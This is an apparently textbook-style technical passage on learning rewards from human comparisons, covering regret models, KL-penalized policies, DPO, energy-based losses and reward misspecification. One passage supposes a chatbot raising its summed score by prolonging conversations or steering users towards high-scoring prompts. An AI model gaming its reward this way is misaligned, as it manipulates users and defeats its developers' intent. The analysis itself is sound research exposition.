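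Someone who trains a reward model on complete single-turn answers therefore doesn't have to decide whether annotators judge outcomes or decisions, and the evidence from the delivery game doesn't count against the usual loss. *From r to* $Q^*$*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) covers this setting. According to Khorasani and colleagues, its theory also requires deterministic transitions.

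### Where the difference returns

If annotators compare unfinished answers, the values at the end are no longer zero. An annotator who judges "Light" and "Dark" by the reward so far is indifferent when all the reward comes with the last word. But the best completions are worth 3 and 1, respectively, so the regret model predicts that 88% of annotators prefer "Light". Potential shaping doesn't change advantages, so the model makes the same prediction however the reward is divided between the two words, and these comparisons can't reveal the division.

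In a conversation, a reply also affects what happens later. Suppose a user reports a bug. A quick guess earns a reward of 1 now and leaves 2 to gain from the rest of the conversation, while a clarifying question earns 0 now but leaves 5. An annotator who judges only the immediate reward prefers the guess 73% of the time, while one who judges by advantage compares the totals, 3 and 5, and prefers the question 88% of the time.

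Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems trained them to maximize the score of each reply separately, as if the discount factor were 0. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because the chatbot would guess what the user wants when it should ask. But it is correct for any discount factor if the scores are advantages, since the reply with the highest advantage is the best one for the whole conversation.

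Adding up the scores over a conversation can cause the same problem as the driver's endless loop. Each prompt has its own undetermined constant, so a chatbot trained on the total could raise that total by prolonging the conversation or by steering the user towards prompts whose constants happen to be high.

When an assistant uses tools, luck can affect the outcome again. Suppose it can repair a database directly or back it up first. The direct repair earns a reward of 10 if it works, but 10% of the time it destroys data, for a reward of −50, so its average reward is 4. Backing up first takes longer but guarantees a reward of 9. If an annotator compares a successful direct repair with a repair made after a backup, the return model predicts a 73% chance that they prefer the direct repair, and the regret model predicts less than 1%. Both transcripts are complete and begin with the same request,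 so the predictions differ only because of luck. To judge by regret, the annotator has to know how often direct repairs fail, which a successful transcript doesn't show.

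## From the inferred reward to the trained policy

A reward model only scores responses, so the developer has to use its scores to train a policy, a language model that writes good ones. The usual method introduces a second softmax. The first describes how annotators choose between two responses, and the second describes how the trained language model distributes probability over all the responses it could write.

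### The best policy under a penalty

The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage of training. The developer looks for a policy $\pi$ that scores well without moving too far from it, which for a given prompt means maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

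The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}$$

Taking logs gives $r(x,y) = \lambda \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \lambda \log Z(x)$. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference policy cancels and leaves

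$$\lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and normalized.

If the reference policy is uniform over $K$ responses, the KL divergence equals $\log K$ minus the entropy of $\pi$. The KL penalty is then equivalent to an entropy bonus, and the optimum is the softmax of MaxEnt IRL. This may be why *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) credits the formula to the 2008 paper on MaxEnt IRL, although *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits it to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023).

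The best policy has a formula, but it is hard to sample from because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so developers use reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward for each is its score minus $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses whose reward was higher than expected.

### Two choosers and two coefficients

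In MaxEnt IRL, the fitted model of the demonstrator is a policy. Once the analyst has fitted the driver's reward, the softmax used in the fitting gives the probability of each route, and a car that chooses routes with those probabilities drives like the driver.

In reward modeling, the person who labels and the model that writes are different agents. The rationality coefficient β describes how consistently annotators pick the better response. The KL coefficient λ is a setting that the developer chooses. (Many papers use the letter β for λ, which makes the two easy to confuse.)

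Suppose A and B are the only possible responses to a prompt, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, annotators prefer A 73.1% of the time. The trained policy's log-odds are

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\lambda}$$

With a uniform reference policy, the trained policy produces A 73.1% of the time at λ = 1 and 99.995% of the time at λ = 0.1. The table shows the effect of other reference policies.

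| Reference's probability of A | Policy at λ = 10 | Policy at λ = 1 | Policy at λ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

The policy writes each response as often as annotators would choose it if the reference is uniform and λ, measured on the scale of the reward model's scores, equals 1. Those scores are β times the annotators' reward, so on the annotators' own scale the condition is λ = 1/β. With any other λ, the policy matches the annotators' choice probabilities only if the reference is already proportional to $e^{(1 - 1/\lambda) r}$, and nothing in language model training would make it so.

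The annotators' consistency also affects the policy. If their β is 2, the reward model learns a gap of 2 between A and B, and at λ = 0.5 with a uniform reference the policy writes A 98.2% of the time. If their β were 1, the gap would be 1 and the policy would write A 88.1% of the time. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving λ.

Under a KL penalty, the trained policy's probabilities depend on the gaps between scores as well as their order. With a uniform reference and λ = 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, whereas scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 give 49%, 44% and 7%. This limits the argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, which is enough for a system that always picks the top-scoring response.

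Whether the policy should agree with the annotators depends on why they disagree with each other, but the Bradley-Terry likelihood is the same whether they disagree about a fact or a matter of taste. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about it but shouldn't assert it half the time. If the annotators instead disagree about whether coffee is better than tea, a model that always recommends coffee has dropped a legitimate preference.

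### Matching the annotators' preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat the mismatch as a bias to remove, at least on prompts without a single correct answer. Even a perfect reward model doesn't prevent it. If annotators are evenly split between coffee and tea, the two rewards are equal, so a policy that starts out suggesting coffee 99% of the time, like its reference policy, still does so after training, at any λ. Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores the minority's preference.

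Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a regularizer $R(\pi)$ that makes the optimal policy a softmax over the reward model's own scores. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$ and $r_i$ its score. Maximizing $\sum_i \pi_i \big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)$ subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, with multiplier $\mu$, requires

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \mu = 0$$

The softmax satisfies $r_i = \log \pi_i + \text{constant}$. Since $R + \pi R'$ is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, a regularizer that produces the softmax must obey

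$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

and integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

Neither constant affects the optimum. $C_1$ adds the same amount for every policy, and $C_2/\pi_i$ contributes $\pi_i \cdot C_2/\pi_i = C_2$ for each response. The remaining objective is the expected score plus the policy's entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy. The remedy is therefore the maximum-entropy objective behind MaxEnt IRL, with no reference policy and no coefficient to tune.

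The method didn't work on text without a modification. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training, and its outputs no longer read like human writing. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of tokens a model chooses among at each step. Xiao and colleagues suggest that nearly all token sequences are meaningless and that the reward model may not score them reliably. The reference policy had kept the language model away from these sequences.

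The *conditional* version uses the reference again, as a filter. It applies the new regularizer to responses to which the reference gives a probability of at least α, and the ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1 to the rest. In theory, the policy then matches the softmax among responses that meet the threshold. The experiments used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but at most ten complete responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.1 or more. The code therefore presumably applies the threshold to individual tokens, which the theorem doesn't cover.

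Xiao and colleagues measured the match by sampling two responses to each test prompt and computing the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for the pair and the reward model's. They also varied the scale of the reward by dividing the fitted scores by a constant.

| Model | Scores divided by | Divergence, standard training | Divergence, conditional matching (best α) | Reduction |
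| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |

The abstract reports an improvement of 29% to 41%, a range that uses the best setting for each model. The 41% comes from dividing the scores by 0.1, which makes the target much sharper than the preferences the reward model had fitted. A pair that annotators split 73 to 27 becomes 99.995 to 0.005 in the target, so a policy that matches the target doesn't match the annotators' preferences.

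The remaining divergence is also large. A policy that always wrote the same response, with a 21% probability under the reward model, would have a divergence of about 1.57. In the Llama run with that divergence, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and the entropy of the outputs fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the regularizer is supposed to increase it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses that are already likely under the reference model.

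A deeper problem is that the softmax assigns probability to each wording separately, so an opinion can get more total probability because there are more ways to word it. If there are 1,000 ways to recommend coffee and 10 ways to recommend tea, all with the same score, a policy that matches the softmax exactly recommends coffee 99% of the time, even though annotators are evenly split between the two.

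### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the best policy can also be read backwards. For any policy $\pi$, it gives a reward for which that policy is optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model. The term $\lambda \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the score difference, and the sum that made the optimum hard to use disappears. The loss for one comparison becomes

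$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). It uses the usual reward-modeling loss but replaces the separate network's score with the *implicit reward*, $\hat r(x,y) = \lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If annotators prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, the fit sets the difference in implicit reward to 1. At λ = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the policy's log-odds of A over B must be 10, so it writes A 99.995% of the time, the same as in the two-stage method.

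One gradient step changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\lambda\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\, \Big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

The direct preference optimization (DPO) update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

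The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent. Subtracting $\lambda \log Z(x)$ from any reward gives an implicit reward of the required form, and it doesn't change the preferences because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. But this assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, as *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes explicit. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes two ways DPO can fall short. The policy class may be unable to express the true log-odds of preference, or minimizing the logistic loss may not lead to good preference decisions.

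DPO resembles IRL in that it looks for a reward under which a policy is optimal. Ordinary MaxEnt IRL searches over rewards and requires planning to find the optimal policy for each one. DPO searches over policies instead and uses a formula to get each policy's implicit reward. Since every candidate policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, the fit needs no inner planning loop. Rawat excludes RLHF from IRL partly because the analyst first learns a reward and then solves for a policy, which isn't true of DPO. His other reason still applies, because the fitted policy doesn't rationalize the behavior of the annotators, who chose between responses but didn't write any.

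In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than a standard reinforcement learning method and did at least as well in summarization and single-turn dialogue. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which DPO did worse than training with a separate reward model. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning scores new responses from the current policy, while DPO uses a fixed dataset.

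### More than one minimizer

In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (ICML 2025), Hong, Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO is not always equivalent to the two-stage method. When Bradley-Terry holds, the optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss, but they prove that other policies also minimize it whenever some response never appears in a comparison.

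Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −5, the reference policy is uniform, and λ = 1. Annotators compare A with B any number of times but never see C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimum of the KL-penalized objective | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% | 2.72 |
| Another minimizer of the DPO loss | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 2.72 |

The loss depends only on the odds of A to B, so it is the same for these policies, even though the second one produces the worst response 90% of the time.

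This is the normal case in real datasets, where many prompts come with a single comparison. *Aligning Transformers with Continuous Feedback via Energy Rank Alignment* (2024) concludes that the optimal DPO policy then gives the winner a probability of 1 and the loser 0. Only the loser's probability of 0 follows from the loss. The loss approaches zero as the loser's probability does, even if the winner keeps 1% and responses nobody compared get the other 99%.

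*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) takes the more common view that DPO recovers the right policy under mild conditions, and Rafailov and colleagues also claim consistency under suitable assumptions about the data. This doesn't contradict the proof, because those assumptions have to rule out responses that never appear in the data. Papers disagree about whether such an assumption is mild. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls the coverage that DPO needs a strong assumption and cites a proof that DPO may converge to a degenerate distribution.

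The tunnel route that nobody compared showed that a separate reward model has the same ambiguity. A score of 3.5 for C would lead to the policy in the second row of the table. Hong and colleagues nevertheless consider Bradley-Terry adequate for training reward models in general and see the flaw in using it for implicit ones. A better argument for the distinction is that reinforcement learning samples from the policy, so the KL penalty applies to C as soon as the policy starts producing it. DPO updates the policy only on the responses in the dataset, so the probabilities of other responses change as a side effect.

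Hong and colleagues also offer some evidence that the problem arises in practice. They measured the implicit reward of mismatched responses, which are answers to a different prompt. These should score far below a rejected answer to the right prompt, but after DPO training they didn't score much lower.

### Putting the other responses back

Their alternative changes the choice set. Instead of the probability that one response beats another, it models the probability that a response beats all others:

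$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

They call this an *energy-based* model, meaning one that defines probabilities by exponentiating a score. It is also the MaxEnt IRL likelihood, with every possible response in the denominator. Changing any one score relative to the rest changes the predicted probabilities, so the ideal fit is unique up to the usual constant for each prompt. The proof assumes that people could prefer only a finite set of responses and that the reward of all others goes to minus infinity.

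The familiar problem of the denominator returns with the full choice set, and so does the familiar solution of sampling it. For each comparison, the practical loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat r(x, y_c)}}{e^{\hat r(x, y_c)} + e^{\hat r(x, y_r)} + \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{N}} e^{\hat r(x, y')}}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a set of mismatched responses borrowed from other prompts. If $\mathcal{N}$ is empty, this is the DPO loss. The method treats the chosen response as if it had beaten every other possible response, when it only beat the ones in the dataset. Nobody compares it with the borrowed responses, although it is safe to assume that an answer to the wrong question is worse.

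In the 2024 preprint, Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with λ = 0.01. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the percentage of answers that a judge prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's, here adjusted for length, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| Training on pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 8.2% | 6.44 |
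| DPO | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| Energy-based loss, 1 borrowed response | 21.1% | 7.29 |
| Energy-based loss, 2 borrowed responses | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| Energy-based loss, 6 borrowed responses | 16.6% | 7.57 |
| DPO with a constant margin | 22.3% | 7.67 |
| Energy-based loss with a constant margin | 23.0% | 7.68 |

With one preferred and three rejected responses per prompt, the model trained with the new loss scored 22.0% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.0% for a version of DPO based on the Plackett-Luce model. DPO also began to overfit after one pass through the data, while the model trained with the new loss kept improving until the end of the second pass.

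These results support the method more than they support the theory. The approximation should improve as the number of sampled responses grows, but with preference pairs, using six borrowed responses did worse on AlpacaEval than using one. Adding a constant to the rejected response's score, a change unrelated to uniqueness, improved DPO by more than the new loss did and left only a small gap between them. The borrowed responses may help simply by keeping the policy from drifting towards irrelevant text, and Hong and colleagues describe them as a form of regularization. GPT-4 labeled the training data and GPT-4 models judged both tests, so the gains measure agreement with GPT-4 more than agreement with people. The method also needs more computation and memory, which its developers call a major handicap.

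### A reward from the model's own probabilities

DPO obtains a reward by comparing a trained model with its reference model. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that a single language model already contains a useful reward, without any preference data. They call it the *endogenous reward*.

Language models learn by predicting the next token in existing text, so the people who wrote that text are in effect demonstrators. For each possible next token $a$ after the text $s$, the model computes a number $\ell(s,a)$, called a *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues interpret the logits as soft Q-values. With β = 1, the soft value of a state is $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}$. Running the soft Q-value recursion backwards gives a reward for each token:

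$$r(s,a) = \ell(s,a) - V(s') = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the text with $a$ added. Along a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, and the value after the last token is zero. The total is

$$R(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

so the endogenous reward of a response is its log-probability plus a constant for the prompt.

The link between next-token prediction and IRL is sound. Belomestny and colleagues showed that any policy that gives every action some probability is the maximum causal entropy policy for some reward, so fitting the policy by next-token prediction and fitting an unrestricted reward by MaxEnt IRL are the same maximum-likelihood problem. Because the problems are the same, treating next-token prediction as IRL adds no information about quality. Li and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry loss as a special case of this approach, with one winner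 and one loser in place of the demonstrators and their strongest competitor. However, an annotator's comparison contains a judgment that a log of existing text doesn't.

The practical claim is that the endogenous reward outperforms methods that ask a language model to judge responses, and can outperform reward models trained on human labels. This is plausible when the worse response is also less likely, especially for a model fine-tuned on good answers. The reward should fail when a bad answer is common. Suppose a model gives a popular misconception a probability of 20% and the correct answer 5%. The misconception's endogenous reward is then higher by $\log 4 = 1.39$. If preference training changes these probabilities to 10% and 40%, DPO's implicit reward favors the correct answer by $\lambda \log 16$, because it measures how much training changed each answer's probability. Longer answers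 also tend to have lower total log-probability, whatever their quality.

Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves an error bound. When a model imitates demonstrators token by token, one unusual token can lead it into text unlike anything it learned from, and errors compound. Their upper bound on the resulting performance gap grows with the square of the response length for the original model but only linearly after reinforcement learning, although a better bound doesn't guarantee a better model.

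The formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows what such training can change. If the original model $\pi$ serves as the reference and also supplies the reward, the best policy is proportional to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi(y \mid x)/\lambda} = \pi(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\lambda}$$

Likely responses become more likely and unlikely ones less likely, but their ranking stays the same. At λ = 1, the odds of the misconception against the correct answer rise from 4:1 to 16:1.

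## When the model of the chooser is wrong

People misread, get tired, favor long answers and plan only a few steps ahead, so their choices don't follow a softmax. Fitting a model that assumes they do still produces a reward, but that reward can be wrong even with unlimited data. IRL researchers have studied this problem mostly for demonstrations. Some of the failures they found also occur with pairwise comparisons, but others can't.

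### A reward or a bias?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns, a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$ that maps rewards to policies. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An analyst who sees the policy $\pi$ can accept any pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

This rules out no reward at all. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. Three explanations therefore fit a driver who always takes the river road:

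- She has no preferences and takes the river road regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each turn she actually makes and 0 for any other, and always picks the turn with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for each turn she makes and 0 for any other, and always picks the turn with the lowest immediate reward.

Watching her in more cities doesn't help, because each explanation applies in every city. This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, which preserves the optimal policies, because here the second and third rewards are exact opposites.

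Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably recover the true pair $(p, R)$. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. If the flipped planner is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy as $(p, R)$, and describing it takes only the few extra symbols needed to flip two signs. The three explanations above are probably simpler than the truth, since they need little more than a description of the policy itself. The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs *normative assumptions* about the reward or the planner, which observation alone can't supply.

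Because of the same sign flip, no number of comparisons can distinguish an annotator who tries to pick the better response from one with the opposite tastes who tries to pick the worse one. For example, an annotator with $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 2 and 0 for responses A and B picks A 88% of the time. An annotator with $\beta = -1$ and rewards of −2 and 0 has the same log-odds, $(-1)(-2 - 0) = 2$, and so picks A equally often.

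Reward modelers settle this by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. They have a better reason to assume it than an analyst watching a driver, because they told the annotators to pick the better response. That instruction is evidence beyond the choices themselves, though it only helps if annotators follow it.

Partial biases are a more realistic worry. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 62% of the time. They may value the extra detail at 0.5 in reward, or they may not value it at all and mistake length for thoroughness. The Bradley-Terry loss attributes the whole effect to the reward in either case. A developer who wants to remove the effect must first decide that it is a mistake, which is again a normative assumption.

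### Which errors the fit tolerates

Suppose the analyst assumes a specific planner, but a slightly wrong one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out when the inferred reward is still good enough. Let $f$ be the assumed map from rewards to behavior and $g$ the real one. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The inference succeeds if $\hat R$ and $R^*$ have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter criterion, if they rank all policies in the same order.

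For an analyst who assumes a softmax over optimal Q-values, the guarantees are as follows.

| Error in the assumed model | Same optimal policies? | Same order of all policies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong $\beta$ | Yes | Yes |
| $\beta$ really varies from state to state | Yes | No |
| The person follows some other random rule, but the best actions are always the most likely | Yes | No |
| Wrong discount factor | No | No |
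| Wrong transition probabilities | No | No |

The maximum causal entropy model also tolerates a wrong weight on entropy, but it tolerates no other error if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error at all, so it is safer to assume some noise.

A wrong $\beta$ does just as little harm to the ranking when the reward is learned from comparisons, since it only rescales the scores. The last two rows of the table don't apply when annotators compare complete answers to a prompt, because the likelihood then contains no discount factor or transition probabilities. When they compare clips of longer behavior, the discount factor matters if they discount later rewards. Transition probabilities matter only if annotators judge decisions by their regret instead of adding up the rewards in each clip.

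In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Two years later they proved that it might not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards by removing everything that potential shaping and redistribution can change, scaling what remains to length 1, and taking half the distance between the results. Rewards that order all policies identically are at distance 0, and rewards that order them in reverse are at distance 1. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. The same holds for transition probabilities. (They describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.)

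Even a tiny error in the discount factor can matter. Suppose a driver's discount factor is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.91. Potential shaping at 0.91 doesn't change the fit, so with a potential of 1,000 at the market square and 0 elsewhere, the inferred reward might include an extra 910 for entering the square and −1,000 for leaving it. These terms cancel at a discount factor of 0.91. A planner that uses the correct discount factor of 0.9 instead assigns each visit a value of $910 - 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ and may send the driver through the square for no reason. Planning with 0.91 too doesn't restore the guarantee, because the true reward could contain a similar pair of terms that cancel only at 0.9.

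Few analysts would find a potential of 1,000 at a market square plausible. The theorem allows every possible reward, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding some might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is not excluded.

They also prove that for any continuous model of behavior, including both softmax models, an arbitrarily small change in a person's behavior can reverse the inferred reward. The same construction works for comparisons. If A's reward is 0.004 higher than B's, annotators choose A 50.1% of the time. A slight bias could lower that to 49.9%, which would reverse the inferred preference and put the inferred reward at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one. But the distance ignores the size of the rewards. Choosing B over A loses only 0.004, so the reversal hardly matters in this case.

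### Do better models help?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, but they also construct a bad case. For any dataset of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed model, yet the error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible squared error. In their illustration, which has one recorded action, the demonstrator's probability density is a billion times the model's in an interval around that action, and only for certain values of the reward. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

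They then exclude such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, with curvature at least $c$. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{human}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{model}})\big]$$

where the expectation on the right is over the states the person visits. A better model of the human then guarantees a smaller bound on the error.

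Hong and colleagues tested this in gridworlds where a move went astray 30% of the time. A distant goal had an unknown reward, and a nearer waypoint had a reward of 1. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the risk of going astray, and others were too impatient. In both cases, small differences between the model and the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. In a moon-landing game, ten people supplied demonstrations, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people and mixed it into the assumed model. The reward error fell as the policy's share of the mixture grew. In every experiment, though, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and a neural reward can be wrong in far more ways.

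Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since doubling a reward changes its parameters a lot without changing which policies are better. They also object to the assumption that a unique reward fits the data best. The two papers disagree about discount factors because of that assumption and a limit on the size of rewards. Hong and colleagues show that the harm is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but their assumptions exclude the market square example, with its undetectable values of 910 and −1,000.

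Comparisons allow a similar bound with weaker assumptions. Let $d_i$ be the true score difference for pair $i$ and $\hat d_i$ the fitted one. Let $q_i$ be the real probability that annotators choose the first response, and $p_i = \sigma(d_i)$ the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns under the true reward. If the score is linear in features and the data are unlimited, the true reward's average loss exceeds the fitted reward's by at most the average of $\mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p_i)$. The loss also curves upwards by at least $\kappa$, the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed differences, so the gap in loss is at least $\kappa/2$ times the average squared error. Combining the two gives

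$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat d_i - d_i)^2 \leq \frac{2}{\kappa} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p_i)$$

This bound doesn't require the reward to be unique, since it concerns only the score differences within compared pairs. But like the bound for finite data, it is useful only when those differences are small, because $2/\kappa$ is 19 if no difference exceeds 2 and about 44,000 if differences can reach 10.

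Occasional random clicks shrink the large reward differences we estimate, though they preserve the order. Suppose annotators follow Bradley-Terry, except that they click at random 2% of the time. If we fit each pair separately, true differences of 1, 5 and 10 come out as 0.98, 4.1 and 4.6.

Systematic mistakes harm reward inference more than random ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated several kinds of irrational demonstrators and compared an analyst who knew the type of irrationality with one who always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person. The wrong assumption harmed the inference far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.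 Similarly, if an annotator comparing two responses stops reading each one after the first paragraph, the reward model learns not to penalize a wrong conclusion on the second page.

### Near-duplicate options

Under Luce's axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. This is least plausible when the other options are near copies of one of the two. Suppose a driver likes the river road and the highway equally and takes each half the time. The analyst's map lists ten versions of the highway route that differ only in where she changes lanes. A softmax over all eleven routes gives each the same probability, so it predicts that she takes the river road 9% of the time. She presumably still takes it half the time, because the ten versions are one option to her.

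Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) illustrate this failure in *LESS is More* with a person who can pass on the left or the right. Under the Boltzmann model, adding paths on the right drastically lowers the probability that the person goes left. Their alternative model, LESS, avoids this. They tested it on learning from people's demonstrations with a robot arm.

The error also distorts the inferred reward. If the map lists the highway ten times and the driver takes the river road half the time, MaxEnt IRL has to set the river road's return $\log 10 = 2.3$ above the highway's. On a map that lists the highway only once, this reward predicts that she takes the river road 91% of the time.

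When the driver compares the river road with one version of the highway, the denominator has only two terms, however many copies the map contains. She picks each half the time, so the fit correctly gives them equal scores. But if the analyst uses those scores to predict her choice from the full map, the softmax again gives the river road 9%. The pairwise fit therefore recovers her reward but mispredicts her trips, the reverse of MaxEnt IRL. A language model that matches a softmax over pairwise scores gets choice frequencies wrong in the same way, as with the many ways of recommending coffee.

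Similarity can still distort pairwise data when the two displayed options resemble each other. Suppose A′ is a copy of answer A with one typo. Annotators notice the typo and choose A over A′ 99% of the time. When either one is compared with a very different answer B, the typo hardly matters and annotators split evenly. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and A′ scores of 0.74, 0 and −0.74. It predicts that A beats B 68% of the time and beats A′ only 81% of the time.

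### Scores that depend on the sampled pairs

If Bradley-Terry holds and the pairs connect all the responses, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the scores converge but not the values they converge to. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when the model is wrong, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developer sampled.

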